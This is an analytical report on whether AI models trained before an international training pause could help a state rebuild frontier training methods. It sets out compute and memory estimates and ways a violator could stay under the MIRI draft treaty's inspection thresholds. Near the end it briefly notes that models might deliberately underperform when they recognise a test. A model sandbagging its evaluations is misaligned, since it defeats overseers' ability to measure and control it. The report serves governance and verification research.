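# Limits on existing AI models' research ability under a training pause

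## A training pause and the models that exist when it starts

A training pause is an agreement to stop training AI models above a stated amount of computation. Supporters expect ever larger training runs to produce systems nobody can control. They target training because it requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors might be able to find. Several groups have drafted such agreements, which deal mostly with models that do not exist yet. But many trained models would already exist when a pause began, and some of them can do part of the engineering involved in building new models.

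### What training leaves behind

A language model consists of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with a user's input to compute an output. The most capable models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer starts with random weights. The developer has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeats these steps over trillions of fragments. In post-training, the developer then adjusts the same weights using smaller sets of examples, or rewards for correct answers, until the model follows instructions or writes code that works.

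Inference means running the finished model. The computer loads the weights, passes an input through them and returns an output, without changing the weights. A user can often get better work out of a model without training it, by writing clearer instructions, connecting it to other software or giving it longer to reason.

The usual measure of such jobs is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. Nvidia's H100, the field's standard chip for comparison, performs about 990 trillion FLOPs a second at 16-bit precision.

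A pause forbids large training jobs but does not affect the model files that earlier jobs produced. These files are easy to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model for as long as the chips last. Developers of open-weight models have published the weights for anyone to download, so nobody has a list of the copies. Every model trained before the pause therefore remains usable unless the parties agree otherwise.

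### The most detailed draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article agreement, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. They use "superintelligence" to mean an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and adjust the agreement's numbers over time.

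| Activity or asset | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | above 10²⁴ FLOP | No party may carry it out |
| Any training run | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The party reports it beforehand; US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Post-training, including any training of a model older than the agreement | above 10²³ FLOP | No party may carry it out |
| A set of linked or co-located chips | above 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must sit in a declared facility open to inspection |
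| Running an existing model | any amount | No limit of its own |

The ban's compute threshold is lower than what developers had already used to train models when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts about 30 above 10²⁵. When the pause began, many of the world's strongest models would therefore be ones that nobody could lawfully train again. The gap between these models and those that could still be lawfully trained might narrow, since better methods make a model of a given training size more capable each year. That is one reason a separate article restricts research into such methods.

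Undeclared clusters may have up to 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, and this limit works together with the training limits. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to perform the 10²² operations at which monitoring starts, about 73 days to reach the cap on post-training, and two years to perform the 10²⁴ at which the ban starts. The chip rule is therefore a much weaker obstacle to modifying an old model than to building a new one of forbidden size.

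For a training run in the monitored band, the developer hands over all the training code, gives supervised access to the data, and uses only techniques from an approved list. Inspectors would check the declared facilities with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs. They could also limit the cabling between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs far more bandwidth than inference. With those methods, chips on slow cables can run models but cannot practically train large ones. If inspectors cannot confirm compliance, the operator has to switch the chips off.

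These measures separate training from inference so that inference can continue. Scher and colleagues consider continued use of existing services such as ChatGPT legitimate, and an incentive for states to join. They would also allow continued use of open-weight models because nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, though inspectors might be able to stop large modifications.

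They justify this permission by arguing that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. They accepted this gap in verification because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their output to matter much. If a pause came only after models could substantially automate AI development, they say, governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures.

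That judgement is now dated. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has expert staff, many chips and the freedom to train any model it wants. A party working in secret during a pause would have less of each, so the same speedup can't be assumed to apply to it. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that inference contributes little.

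### How other proposals treat existing models

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a rival plan for a pause of about ten years, during which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the co-authors, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips restrict certain operations that training requires. Existing models would run on them very efficiently. He added that the chips could be designed to run only approved models. This would give governments some control over which retained models stay in use, at least on the new chips. Without that restriction, the plan would fill data centres with hardware suited to running existing models.

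Other proposals set limits by training compute and add tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals whose lowest thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Under many of them, a developer may continue developing a model or deploy it only if test results allow, and one list of dangerous capabilities that evaluators might test for includes AI development. Limits on deployment are more relevant here than caps on training because they govern the use of finished models. But they were designed for new models, so a treaty would have to state that they also apply to existing ones.

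### Know-how and breakout time

Training a frontier model requires methods as well as chips and data: how to design the network, select data, split one job across thousands of chips, and set rewards in post-training. Companies keep much of this knowledge in private code and their staff's memory. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to restrict. In a pause of ten years or more, these people would take other jobs, forget details and retire, while companies or governments might lock the code away. Resuming would then get harder with time, which is part of what the parties would want from a pause. This is plausible but not certain, since a laboratory that foresaw the end of the pause could write everything down.

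Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from earlier research that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that rate is right, a party that had lost two years' worth of methods would need about nine times the computation to get an equally capable model.

Retained models can fill part of this gap. A model trained before the pause has absorbed a great deal of published research and code, and this knowledge stays available after researchers retire or forget it. Given chips to run on, the model can write training software, run small experiments and diagnose their failures. It cannot supply the chips for a large run and may lack trade secrets that never appeared in its training data, but a competent model still gives someone working from old papers an advantage over someone with the papers alone.

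The consequences for the pause depend on breakout time, which is how long a party would need, after deciding to break the agreement, to build a model that exceeds the agreement's limits. Existing estimates are based mainly on hardware. Scher and colleagues concede that breakout may be fast if AI chips are left in existence, whereas a country might need a decade or more if the parties had dismantled the chips and the factories. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, chiefly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice.

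A party can prepare hardware and methods in parallel, so its breakout time is roughly the longer of the two preparations plus the training run. Suppose, for illustration, that a party already has its chips and needs one month to reconnect them, but eighteen months to recover its methods. If retained models cut the eighteen months to six, breakout comes a year sooner. If the same party first had to spend ten years building chip factories, the models' help would save no time. The ability of old models therefore matters most under the kind of pause that Scher and colleagues propose, where the chips stay and keep working. Under such a pause, lost know-how may delay a violator less than the treaty's drafters expect.

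### Five terms a treaty could add

Deletion would require holders of a covered model to destroy every copy of its weights. Escrow would require them to seal the copies in storage, where nobody may run them until agreed conditions are met. Under supervised custody, the weights would stay in inspected facilities, and operators could run them only for permitted work. Capability removal would require developers to change a model, or the way they train it, so that it cannot do AI research. A ban on AI-assisted training research would leave the weights as they are but forbid people to use any model to develop training methods.

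Deletion, escrow and capability removal all regulate a model's weights. To check compliance with deletion or escrow, an inspector has to find out where the copies are and what state they are in. Capability removal specifies what the weights must be like and then lets people use them. The research ban regulates conduct, so an inspector has to find out what people are doing with a model, wherever their copy came from. Supervised custody regulates both the weights and conduct, since it fixes where the weights are kept and what they may be used for.

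The MIRI draft already contains both kinds of rule, one on objects in its article on chips and one on conduct in its article on training. An object rule suits chips because they are expensive, hard to make and possible to count. A file of weights has none of these advantages, and an inspector who watches a company erase one copy learns nothing about any others. A conduct rule legally covers even copies that nobody declared or that anyone can download. But its effectiveness depends on how much inspectors can see of what people do on their own machines, and the draft lets them see very little below 16 H100-equivalents.

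### Where talk of a pause stood in December 2026

No government is close to adopting any of these measures. The United States and China had both declined to slow AI through regulation when Nautilus described the hardware plan. The closest they have come to a joint step is an incident-reporting hotline. On 3 December, Trump administration officials met the companies that had signed the White House's AI accord. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern external auditors, board committees and internal controls on how models behave. They include no limit on training or rule on using models for research.

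The companies talk of pacing and use the word "pause" only to reject it. In September, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His plan included coordination with China, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes his warning that agreements with authoritarian governments must deal with secret non-compliance. On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A few hours later, the heads of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on future systems, restricting how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported.

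One of Amodei's proposals does apply to finished models. He wants a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days, as an experiment, and has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days almost too short to discuss.

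Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects of both measures using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that favours a pause. In these estimates, the six-week delay in pre-training, with other research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The 14-day wait postpones the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The comparison is tilted towards the wait because the forecasters apply it to every new model but count the delay only once, and Lifland warns that the effect of the longer waiting period is very uncertain. Even so, the small effect of the delay suggests that a pause in training achieves little while research with existing models continues. The waiting period is a rule on conduct, much like the research ban above, but it covers only the newest model and then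 lapses. Developers can keep using their older models for capability research while it is in force.

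## Why training thresholds do not limit research done by running models

Reconstruction work means using retained models to rebuild lost, withheld or dispersed training methods, and most of it is inference. A researcher gives the model old papers and broken code, the model writes a new version of the code, and the researcher runs it and returns the error messages. However long this continues, nothing the model does counts towards a training threshold. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, or weights. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes techniques that do not change a trained model, such as prompting.

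Counting inference as well as training toward the draft's thresholds would make little difference to a small project, because the computation needed for a useful amount of inference falls far below them.

### What ten billion tokens cost

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about four characters of English. For each token, the chip multiplies every parameter it uses by a number and adds the product to a sum, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, but only about 13 billion are active at a time, according to the engineering report *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026). The compute needed per token therefore depends on the number of active parameters, not the total. This estimate excludes the work of comparing each token with earlier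 ones, which becomes significant in long documents.

A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a research job of ten billion tokens would take about 10²¹ FLOP. An agent, meaning a model set up to work through a long task with software tools, would need more than six years to write that much at 50 tokens a second. Ten billion tokens is an assumption, and the real number could be much higher, but it would have to be ten times higher to reach the 10²² FLOP at which the draft's monitoring starts and a thousand times higher to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which its ban starts.

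### Running the work on sixteen H100s

The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside inspection. A model's weights have to fit in the chips' memory, and sixteen H100s with 80 GB each have 1.28 TB. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the largest open-weight models at around 1 TB. Whether a model fits depends on how many bytes the developer uses to store each weight. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists a larger model, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it would need 1.6 TB and would not fit. At half a byte, the format DeepSeek uses for most of V4-Flash, it would take about 0.8 TB. The remaining memory holds the model's data on each conversation in progress, which limits how many agents can work at once.

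Speed is harder to predict. Sixteen H100s can perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at 8-bit precision, but inference rarely gets close to that. To write one token, a chip has to fetch all the active weights from memory, and its arithmetic units sit idle for most of that time. Operators reduce this idle time by processing many requests together, so that one fetch serves all of them, but each user then waits longer. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) derives theoretical maximum speeds for H100s from these constraints and notes that real systems fall below them. At 1% of peak speed, sixteen H100s would process ten billion tokens in about 37 days, and at 10% in under four days.

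Measurements on a real server fall within this range. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* reports running V4-Flash on a single server with four MI250s, an older AMD accelerator. With 64 requests in progress, the server wrote 1,327 tokens a second. It read faster, at about 7,000 to 10,400 tokens a second, because a model can process the tokens of an existing text in parallel. Writing used roughly 2.4% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, as rated by AMD, and reading used roughly 13–19%.

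If sixteen H100s reached the same 2.4% of their own 16-bit peak with the 50-billion-parameter model, they would write ten billion tokens in about a month. A research project with the same total would probably finish sooner, because many of its tokens would be code, logs and papers that agents read, and models read tokens faster than they write them. The comparison is rough, since the chips and the model differ from those behind the 2.4% figure, and the writing speed excludes periods when requests are starting or finishing.

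The size of that server is a bigger problem for the draft than its speed. Its four accelerators count as only about 1.5 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what the draft leaves uninspected, yet they have 512 GB of memory. The draft measures clusters in operations per second because Scher and colleagues consider that the most important quantity for training. Inference depends at least as much on memory, which the limit does not count, so a party that wanted to run models without inspection could choose slow chips with a lot of memory.

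The amount of hardware needed for a given ability has also been falling. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's base version, before post-training, performs on par with V4-Pro in DeepSeek's own tests, with substantially fewer active parameters and much less memory per conversation. A pause would slow further gains of this kind, but models released before it would remain efficient.

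A cluster that runs long enough eventually uses more computation than the lower threshold. At the measured 2.4% utilization, sixteen H100s would generate about 120 billion tokens in a year, using 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. If the treaty counted inference cumulatively, the operator would have to report this within the first year. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than eighty years.

### The experiments that reconstruction needs

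A model can write a training program without anyone training anything, but someone has to test whether the program works, and those tests count as training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Barnett, one of the MIRI drafters, examines how large such experiments have been. It lists 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models, used in those models or their predecessors. For each innovation, it adds up the computation used to train every model for the original paper, including the comparison runs, and records the speed of the hardware.

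The table gives five of his cases. The last column adds how long the same amount of computation would take on sixteen H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed, as Scher and colleagues assume for training.

| Innovation | Purpose | Computation in the original paper | Hardware, in H100-equivalents | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Divides text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.02 | 10 minutes |
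| Transformer | The network design behind current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.09 | 42 minutes |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.15 | 2.4 hours |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up the comparison of tokens with each other | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.6 | 11 hours |
| ZeRO | Spreads the training of one model over many chips | Negligible | 51 | Needs more chips |

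Barnett then found that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible under either of two caps: eight H100s, or the total computation used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the second cap as about 10²¹ FLOP. The MIRI draft permits twice that hardware and ten times that computation without a report, and its threshold applies to each run separately, whereas Barnett added up all the runs in a paper. Researchers could therefore have made at least half of these innovations under the draft without reporting their work.

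Barnett describes several weaknesses in his method. Papers report successful experiments, so he could not count the computation used in failed ones. He also left out later work that confirmed an innovation in larger models, everything that closed companies keep to themselves, and all of post-training. These gaps could make his estimates of the computation needed for research too low. The estimates could also be too high, because most of the researchers had plenty of computation and no reason to use less. Under a cap, they would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones earlier.

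The computation required has also grown, rising about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a meaningful amount. If that continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. The newest methods, which a violator would most want to recover, would be the hardest to test on a small cluster.

But rebuilding a published method takes less experimentation than discovering it. Someone rebuilding it already knows that it works and can skip the failures that Barnett could not count. They only have to check that their version behaves as the paper describes, which may take a single small run. If a company never published a method, a violator trying to recover it has to search for something that works, with failures along the way.

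Small runs can also add up to a serious research programme. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes about 670 training runs to find the best proportions for models that activate only some of their weights. The largest run used 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which takes sixteen H100s about five hours, and the smallest used 10¹⁸, which takes them about a minute. Every run is well below the monitoring line, but the range implies a total between 7 × 10²⁰ and 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which may well exceed it. The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", meaning the training of many variants to find the best settings, so an inspector could argue for adding the runs together. That would work in a declared facility, where the inspector can see the runs.

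### Methods that need testing at scale

Frontier companies spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that most methods can't be developed on eight H100s. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Violators who have to check their methods in large models need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives the best quantitative evidence for this. The researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had reduced the computation needed to train a language model by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, which together saved less than a factor of ten. They estimate from other research that further improvements would save less than another factor of ten. This leaves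 most of the 22,000-fold reduction unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, in models of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they attribute 88% of the gains they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations whose value grows with scale. These are the Transformer and a correction to the rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. This is a very long extrapolation, because their models had at most 29 million parameters.

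The Transformer's benefit grew with scale, but its inventors did not need scale to find it. They demonstrated it on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. The correction to the 2020 rule is a better example of a discovery that small experiments can miss. The original rule was wrong partly because the researchers had tested small models, where it worked about as well as the corrected rule. It fell behind only in larger models, so a laboratory confined to small ones could have gone on using it without noticing the error. However, both innovations are now published, and any competent retained model will have learned them. The need for scale hinders inventing new methods, or rediscovering secret ones, much more than it hinders rebuilding known ones.

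Economists approach the same question by asking whether labour can substitute for computation in research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent research effort F as a function of research compute K and labour L:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ sets the relative weight of the two inputs, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing chips, for example by choosing their experiments better. When σ is close to 0, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. Suppose a laboratory weights the two inputs equally and a pause takes away 99% of its research compute. It would keep about 35% of its research effort if σ were 2.58, but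 only 1% if σ were near zero.

Whitfill and Wu's data support both answers. They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to staff. Their estimate was 2.58 when they measured research compute in operations, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. On the second measure, a party's research compute depends on how much computing power its chips provide relative to the size of the model it wants to build. A violator with sixteen H100s could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training in a year, a sixth of what a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's requires.

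The data are too weak to settle which version is right, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but if the ratio changed over the years, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

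More recent work has not resolved the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues call the earlier findings inconclusive and note that there are no data on the amount of inference that companies use for research. By their own rough calculation, AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or staff only if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests of AI systems, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual effect at about 9% and rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the same feedback but leaves bottlenecks in experimental and training compute to future research. However, a party rebuilding old methods only has to reach a level that others have already reached, so it doesn't need its progress to keep accelerating.

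Better chips may not improve small research projects run by AI agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's Codex agent carried out eight research projects, first on A6000s, a workstation chip, and then on eight H100s with a matched budget. An automated reviewer scored the resulting papers slightly lower on the better hardware, 4.26 against 4.51. The paper concludes that poor experimental design was holding the agent back. However, the reviewer is unreliable, since it rated such papers more generously than human reviewers did, and none of the projects tested a method at frontier scale. Stronger agents that design better experiments may also reach the limits of their hardware sooner.

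### A fleet of thirty thousand agents

At the measured 2.4% utilization, sixteen H100s could keep about 75 agents running, each writing 50 tokens a second. A government might want many more. Thirty thousand agents writing at that speed all year would produce 47 trillion tokens. With 50 billion active parameters, this would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. Inference for research can therefore exceed the thresholds if the workforce is the size of a large company's, but it stays below them for a small team, which may be enough to rebuild a training pipeline.

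The fleet would need about 760 H100s if they ran at 10% of their 8-bit peak speed, or 7,600 at 1%. The chips would cost roughly $24 million to $240 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. If the fleet were in one building, inspectors would probably find it at 7,600 chips but might miss it at 760.

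A violator could also split the fleet across many small sites. Chips that train one model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas agents can cooperate by sending each other text. The entire output of 30,000 agents is about 50 megabits a second. The draft treats separate machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is 500 times as much. It also treats them as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", which would cover a scattered fleet. To enforce this rule, inspectors would have to find between 48 and 475 small sites and recognise that their ordinary-looking internet traffic belonged to one project.

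A party could also declare the facility, since the draft permits inference there. Thirty thousand agents rebuilding training methods would look much like the same number writing business software, unless inspectors also examined the agents' output.

More agents do not bring proportionally more progress. Parallel researchers duplicate each other's work, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accounts for this with a parameter that makes doubling the effort less than double the rate of progress. The agents would also compete for the same chips to run their experiments. A fleet of 30,000 would achieve more than a team of 75, but probably far less than 400 times as much.

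### The final run still needs a large cluster

To turn recovered methods into a frontier model, a party still has to do the training, which Barnett says may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a few are enough to run the trained model. As long as inspectors can watch the large clusters, a training threshold therefore still prevents a party from using most of what it has recovered.

A training threshold gives less protection once a party decides to break out. Ten thousand H100s running at half their peak speed would complete a run of DeepSeek-V3's size in three and a half days, or in eleven days at a third of that speed. A much larger run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about four months at the higher speed. Relearning how to train such a model might take far longer than the run, but the party could use its retained models to finish that work before it withdrew from the pause, without exceeding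 any threshold.

The threshold would also weaken if retained models improved on the old methods. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly saving from better algorithms that range from threefold to sixtyfold, and argues that models able to automate AI research could continue this progress "through inference alone". If they made training nine times more efficient, which is two years of progress at the lowest rate, a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, or eight months on sixteen H100s. Whether a hidden project could achieve such a gain depends mostly on the dispute over compute bottlenecks. If new methods need large experiments, it would be very hard. If careful thought can replace most of the experiments, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would stop being safe within a few years.

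### Why lower limits do not close the gap

A lower training threshold would restrict only the experiments, not inference, and it would have to be very low to catch most of them. Lowering the monitoring threshold from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP would not affect any of the 670 runs in the scaling study. A threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP would cover them, but a good gaming graphics card can perform that much computation in a few hours. At that level, governments would be regulating university coursework and would have no practical way to find people who ignored the rule.

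A cap on all computation, rather than only training, would mainly restrict commercial services, not research. Barnett describes a cap on an actor's total computation over a given period, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month. Under that cap, the model with 50 billion active parameters could process ten billion tokens a month, enough for the whole project estimated above. A chat service using the same model, with a million users who each need 10,000 tokens a day, would use up its monthly allowance on the first day. Research appears to use much less inference than ordinary commercial services, so a general cap would shut down those services long before it limited researchers.

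A lower limit on cluster size would do more to restrict research, because it would limit both inference and experiments. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible revised limit. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which is too little for open-weight models of around 1 TB but ample for V4-Flash, which needs roughly 150 GB. They would also have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's list. To exclude the AMD server, the limit would have to fall below 1.5 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would then have to look for single machines in offices and university departments, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find even all clusters of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that containing dangerous models by controlling every small cluster able to run them may be prohibitively difficult. He recommends never training such models, but this would not contain those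 that already exist.

A limit on memory would restrict inference more effectively than a limit on speed. Barnett mentions a memory limit as a response to training methods that spread a run over many small sites. It would stop people from using slow chips with large memories instead of fast ones, but to exclude V4-Flash it would have to be lower than the memory of two H100s. It would also have to cover more than AI chips, because existing software can run a language model slowly from ordinary memory without any AI chip, and the AMD server has another terabyte of such memory attached to its main processors.

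## Which models have enough research ability to be covered

Limits on chips and training runs miss small research projects, so negotiators who want to restrict reconstruction work have to restrict particular models, and they need a rule for choosing which ones. A violator keeps a capable assistant if the rule covers too few models, and people lose tools they use for work unrelated to AI research if it covers too many. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily, and a report that AI generates half of the new code at Google.

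### What research ability means

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (including writing and debugging their code), running them and analysing the results. They count any use of AI in this work as automation, from a model that suggests hypotheses to a team of agents that does everything. A treaty's drafters have to choose a threshold between these extremes.

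Barnett sets a very low threshold. He counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm, can substantially help to develop a model that could, or could be modified to do either. The last condition is hard to limit, because further training can make almost any large model better at coding. Scher describes a much higher threshold, at which a secret project can do its research with chips alone, without human experts.

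Neither point fits reconstruction work well. A government that breaks a pause will probably have some experts, so a model can help it a great deal without replacing them. Rebuilding a published method also takes more engineering than originality. A definition suited to this risk would cover any model that, with the best available tools, substantially shortens the time a small expert team needs to rebuild a known training method. That would tie coverage to breakout time, which is what the parties care about.

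Negotiators would still have to put a number on "substantially". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measurements of AI's role in their research, but that neither has proposed a value at which limits would start.

### A score on research tests

The most direct rule would cover every model that scores above a set mark on tests of AI research. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of automation, but most describe features of a company, such as the share of research spending that goes to computation, the number of researchers, and the list of actions that AI may take without human approval. These measures could help a government watch a laboratory before a pause. But inspectors could not use them to classify a file of weights, and would learn little from them once the laboratory had stopped frontier research.

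Two of the measures do apply to models, and the first is the score on existing tests. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions, RE-Bench uses research-engineering problems, and PaperBench tests whether a model can reproduce published papers. Chan and colleagues criticise current tests for focusing on software engineering and neglecting the choice of ideas. This flaw matters less here, because reconstruction work is very similar to reproducing a paper.

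The second measure compares teams of humans, teams of AI agents and mixed teams on the same tasks. Inspectors could adapt it by giving matched groups of engineers sixteen H100s and the same set of old papers, letting half of the groups use the model, and recording how long each group took to produce a working training program. This would answer the treaty question more directly than a test score. But it requires many skilled participants, and Chan and colleagues warn that the results depend on the participants' expertise and are hard to compare over time. It is better suited to setting the threshold with a few well-known models than to judging every new case.

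A model can score too high on a test if the problems come from public websites, because its training data may have included the answers, and it scores too low if evaluators connect it to poor software. Tests also stop distinguishing between strong models once the models all score near the maximum, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. This matters less for a treaty, since a threshold well below the maximum would still work.

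A treaty would also reverse developers' incentives. Companies with good results now tend to publish them, because high scores attract customers and staff. If a high score brought restrictions, a developer would gain from testing its model badly, so inspectors would have to run the tests themselves. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) recommends giving outside auditors the same access as the developer, including the ability to train the model further, versions without safety training, and the best software for running agents.

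### Why a low score proves little

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. This problem remains even if inspectors have full access and better tests. If a model reproduces a paper, evaluators know that it has at least that ability. If it fails, the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have used it poorly, and nobody has a principled method for telling whether they elicited its best performance.

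Their clearest example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows. A project called Naptime then gave it better tools, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An inspector who cleared the model based on the first result would have underestimated its first-attempt success rate by a factor of about fourteen.

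A model can also pick up a skill from material in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component of a task might reach the required level this way. This is especially relevant to reconstruction, because a violator has old papers and code to give the model.

Repeated failure gives a statistical bound, but a weak one. Suppose a model fails 300 separate attempts at a research task. Evaluators can then be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%, provided that nobody changes the tools or the kind of task. A rate of 1% can still be useful to a violator who has an automatic way of recognising a correct result. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is

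$$1-(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

At ten million tokens per attempt, this would take three billion tokens. Sixteen H100s could generate that many in about nine days at the 2.4% utilization measured on the AMD server. Assuming that the attempts are independent favors the violator, since a model that lacks a necessary idea may fail every time for the same reason.

Some models might underperform on purpose if they recognised they were being tested. Researchers have proposed training the model further on the tested skill to reveal its real ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where humans can supply examples, but not for abilities beyond human knowledge. Published training methods come with plenty of examples, so the technique should work better for reconstruction than for many of the dangers they discuss.

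They also accept that tests could, in principle, rule out misuse by people. Evaluators would only have to find the abilities an attacker could find, which might not be all the model has. Reconstruction is a case of this kind, because humans direct the work. But the evaluators have to be better than the attackers at getting results from the model, and a government with its own copy of the weights can train and equip the model just as the evaluators can. A ten-year pause would also give that government far more time than any test lasts. Tests might therefore show that a small group of academics couldn't misuse a model, but they are unlikely to show the same for the states that signed the treaty.

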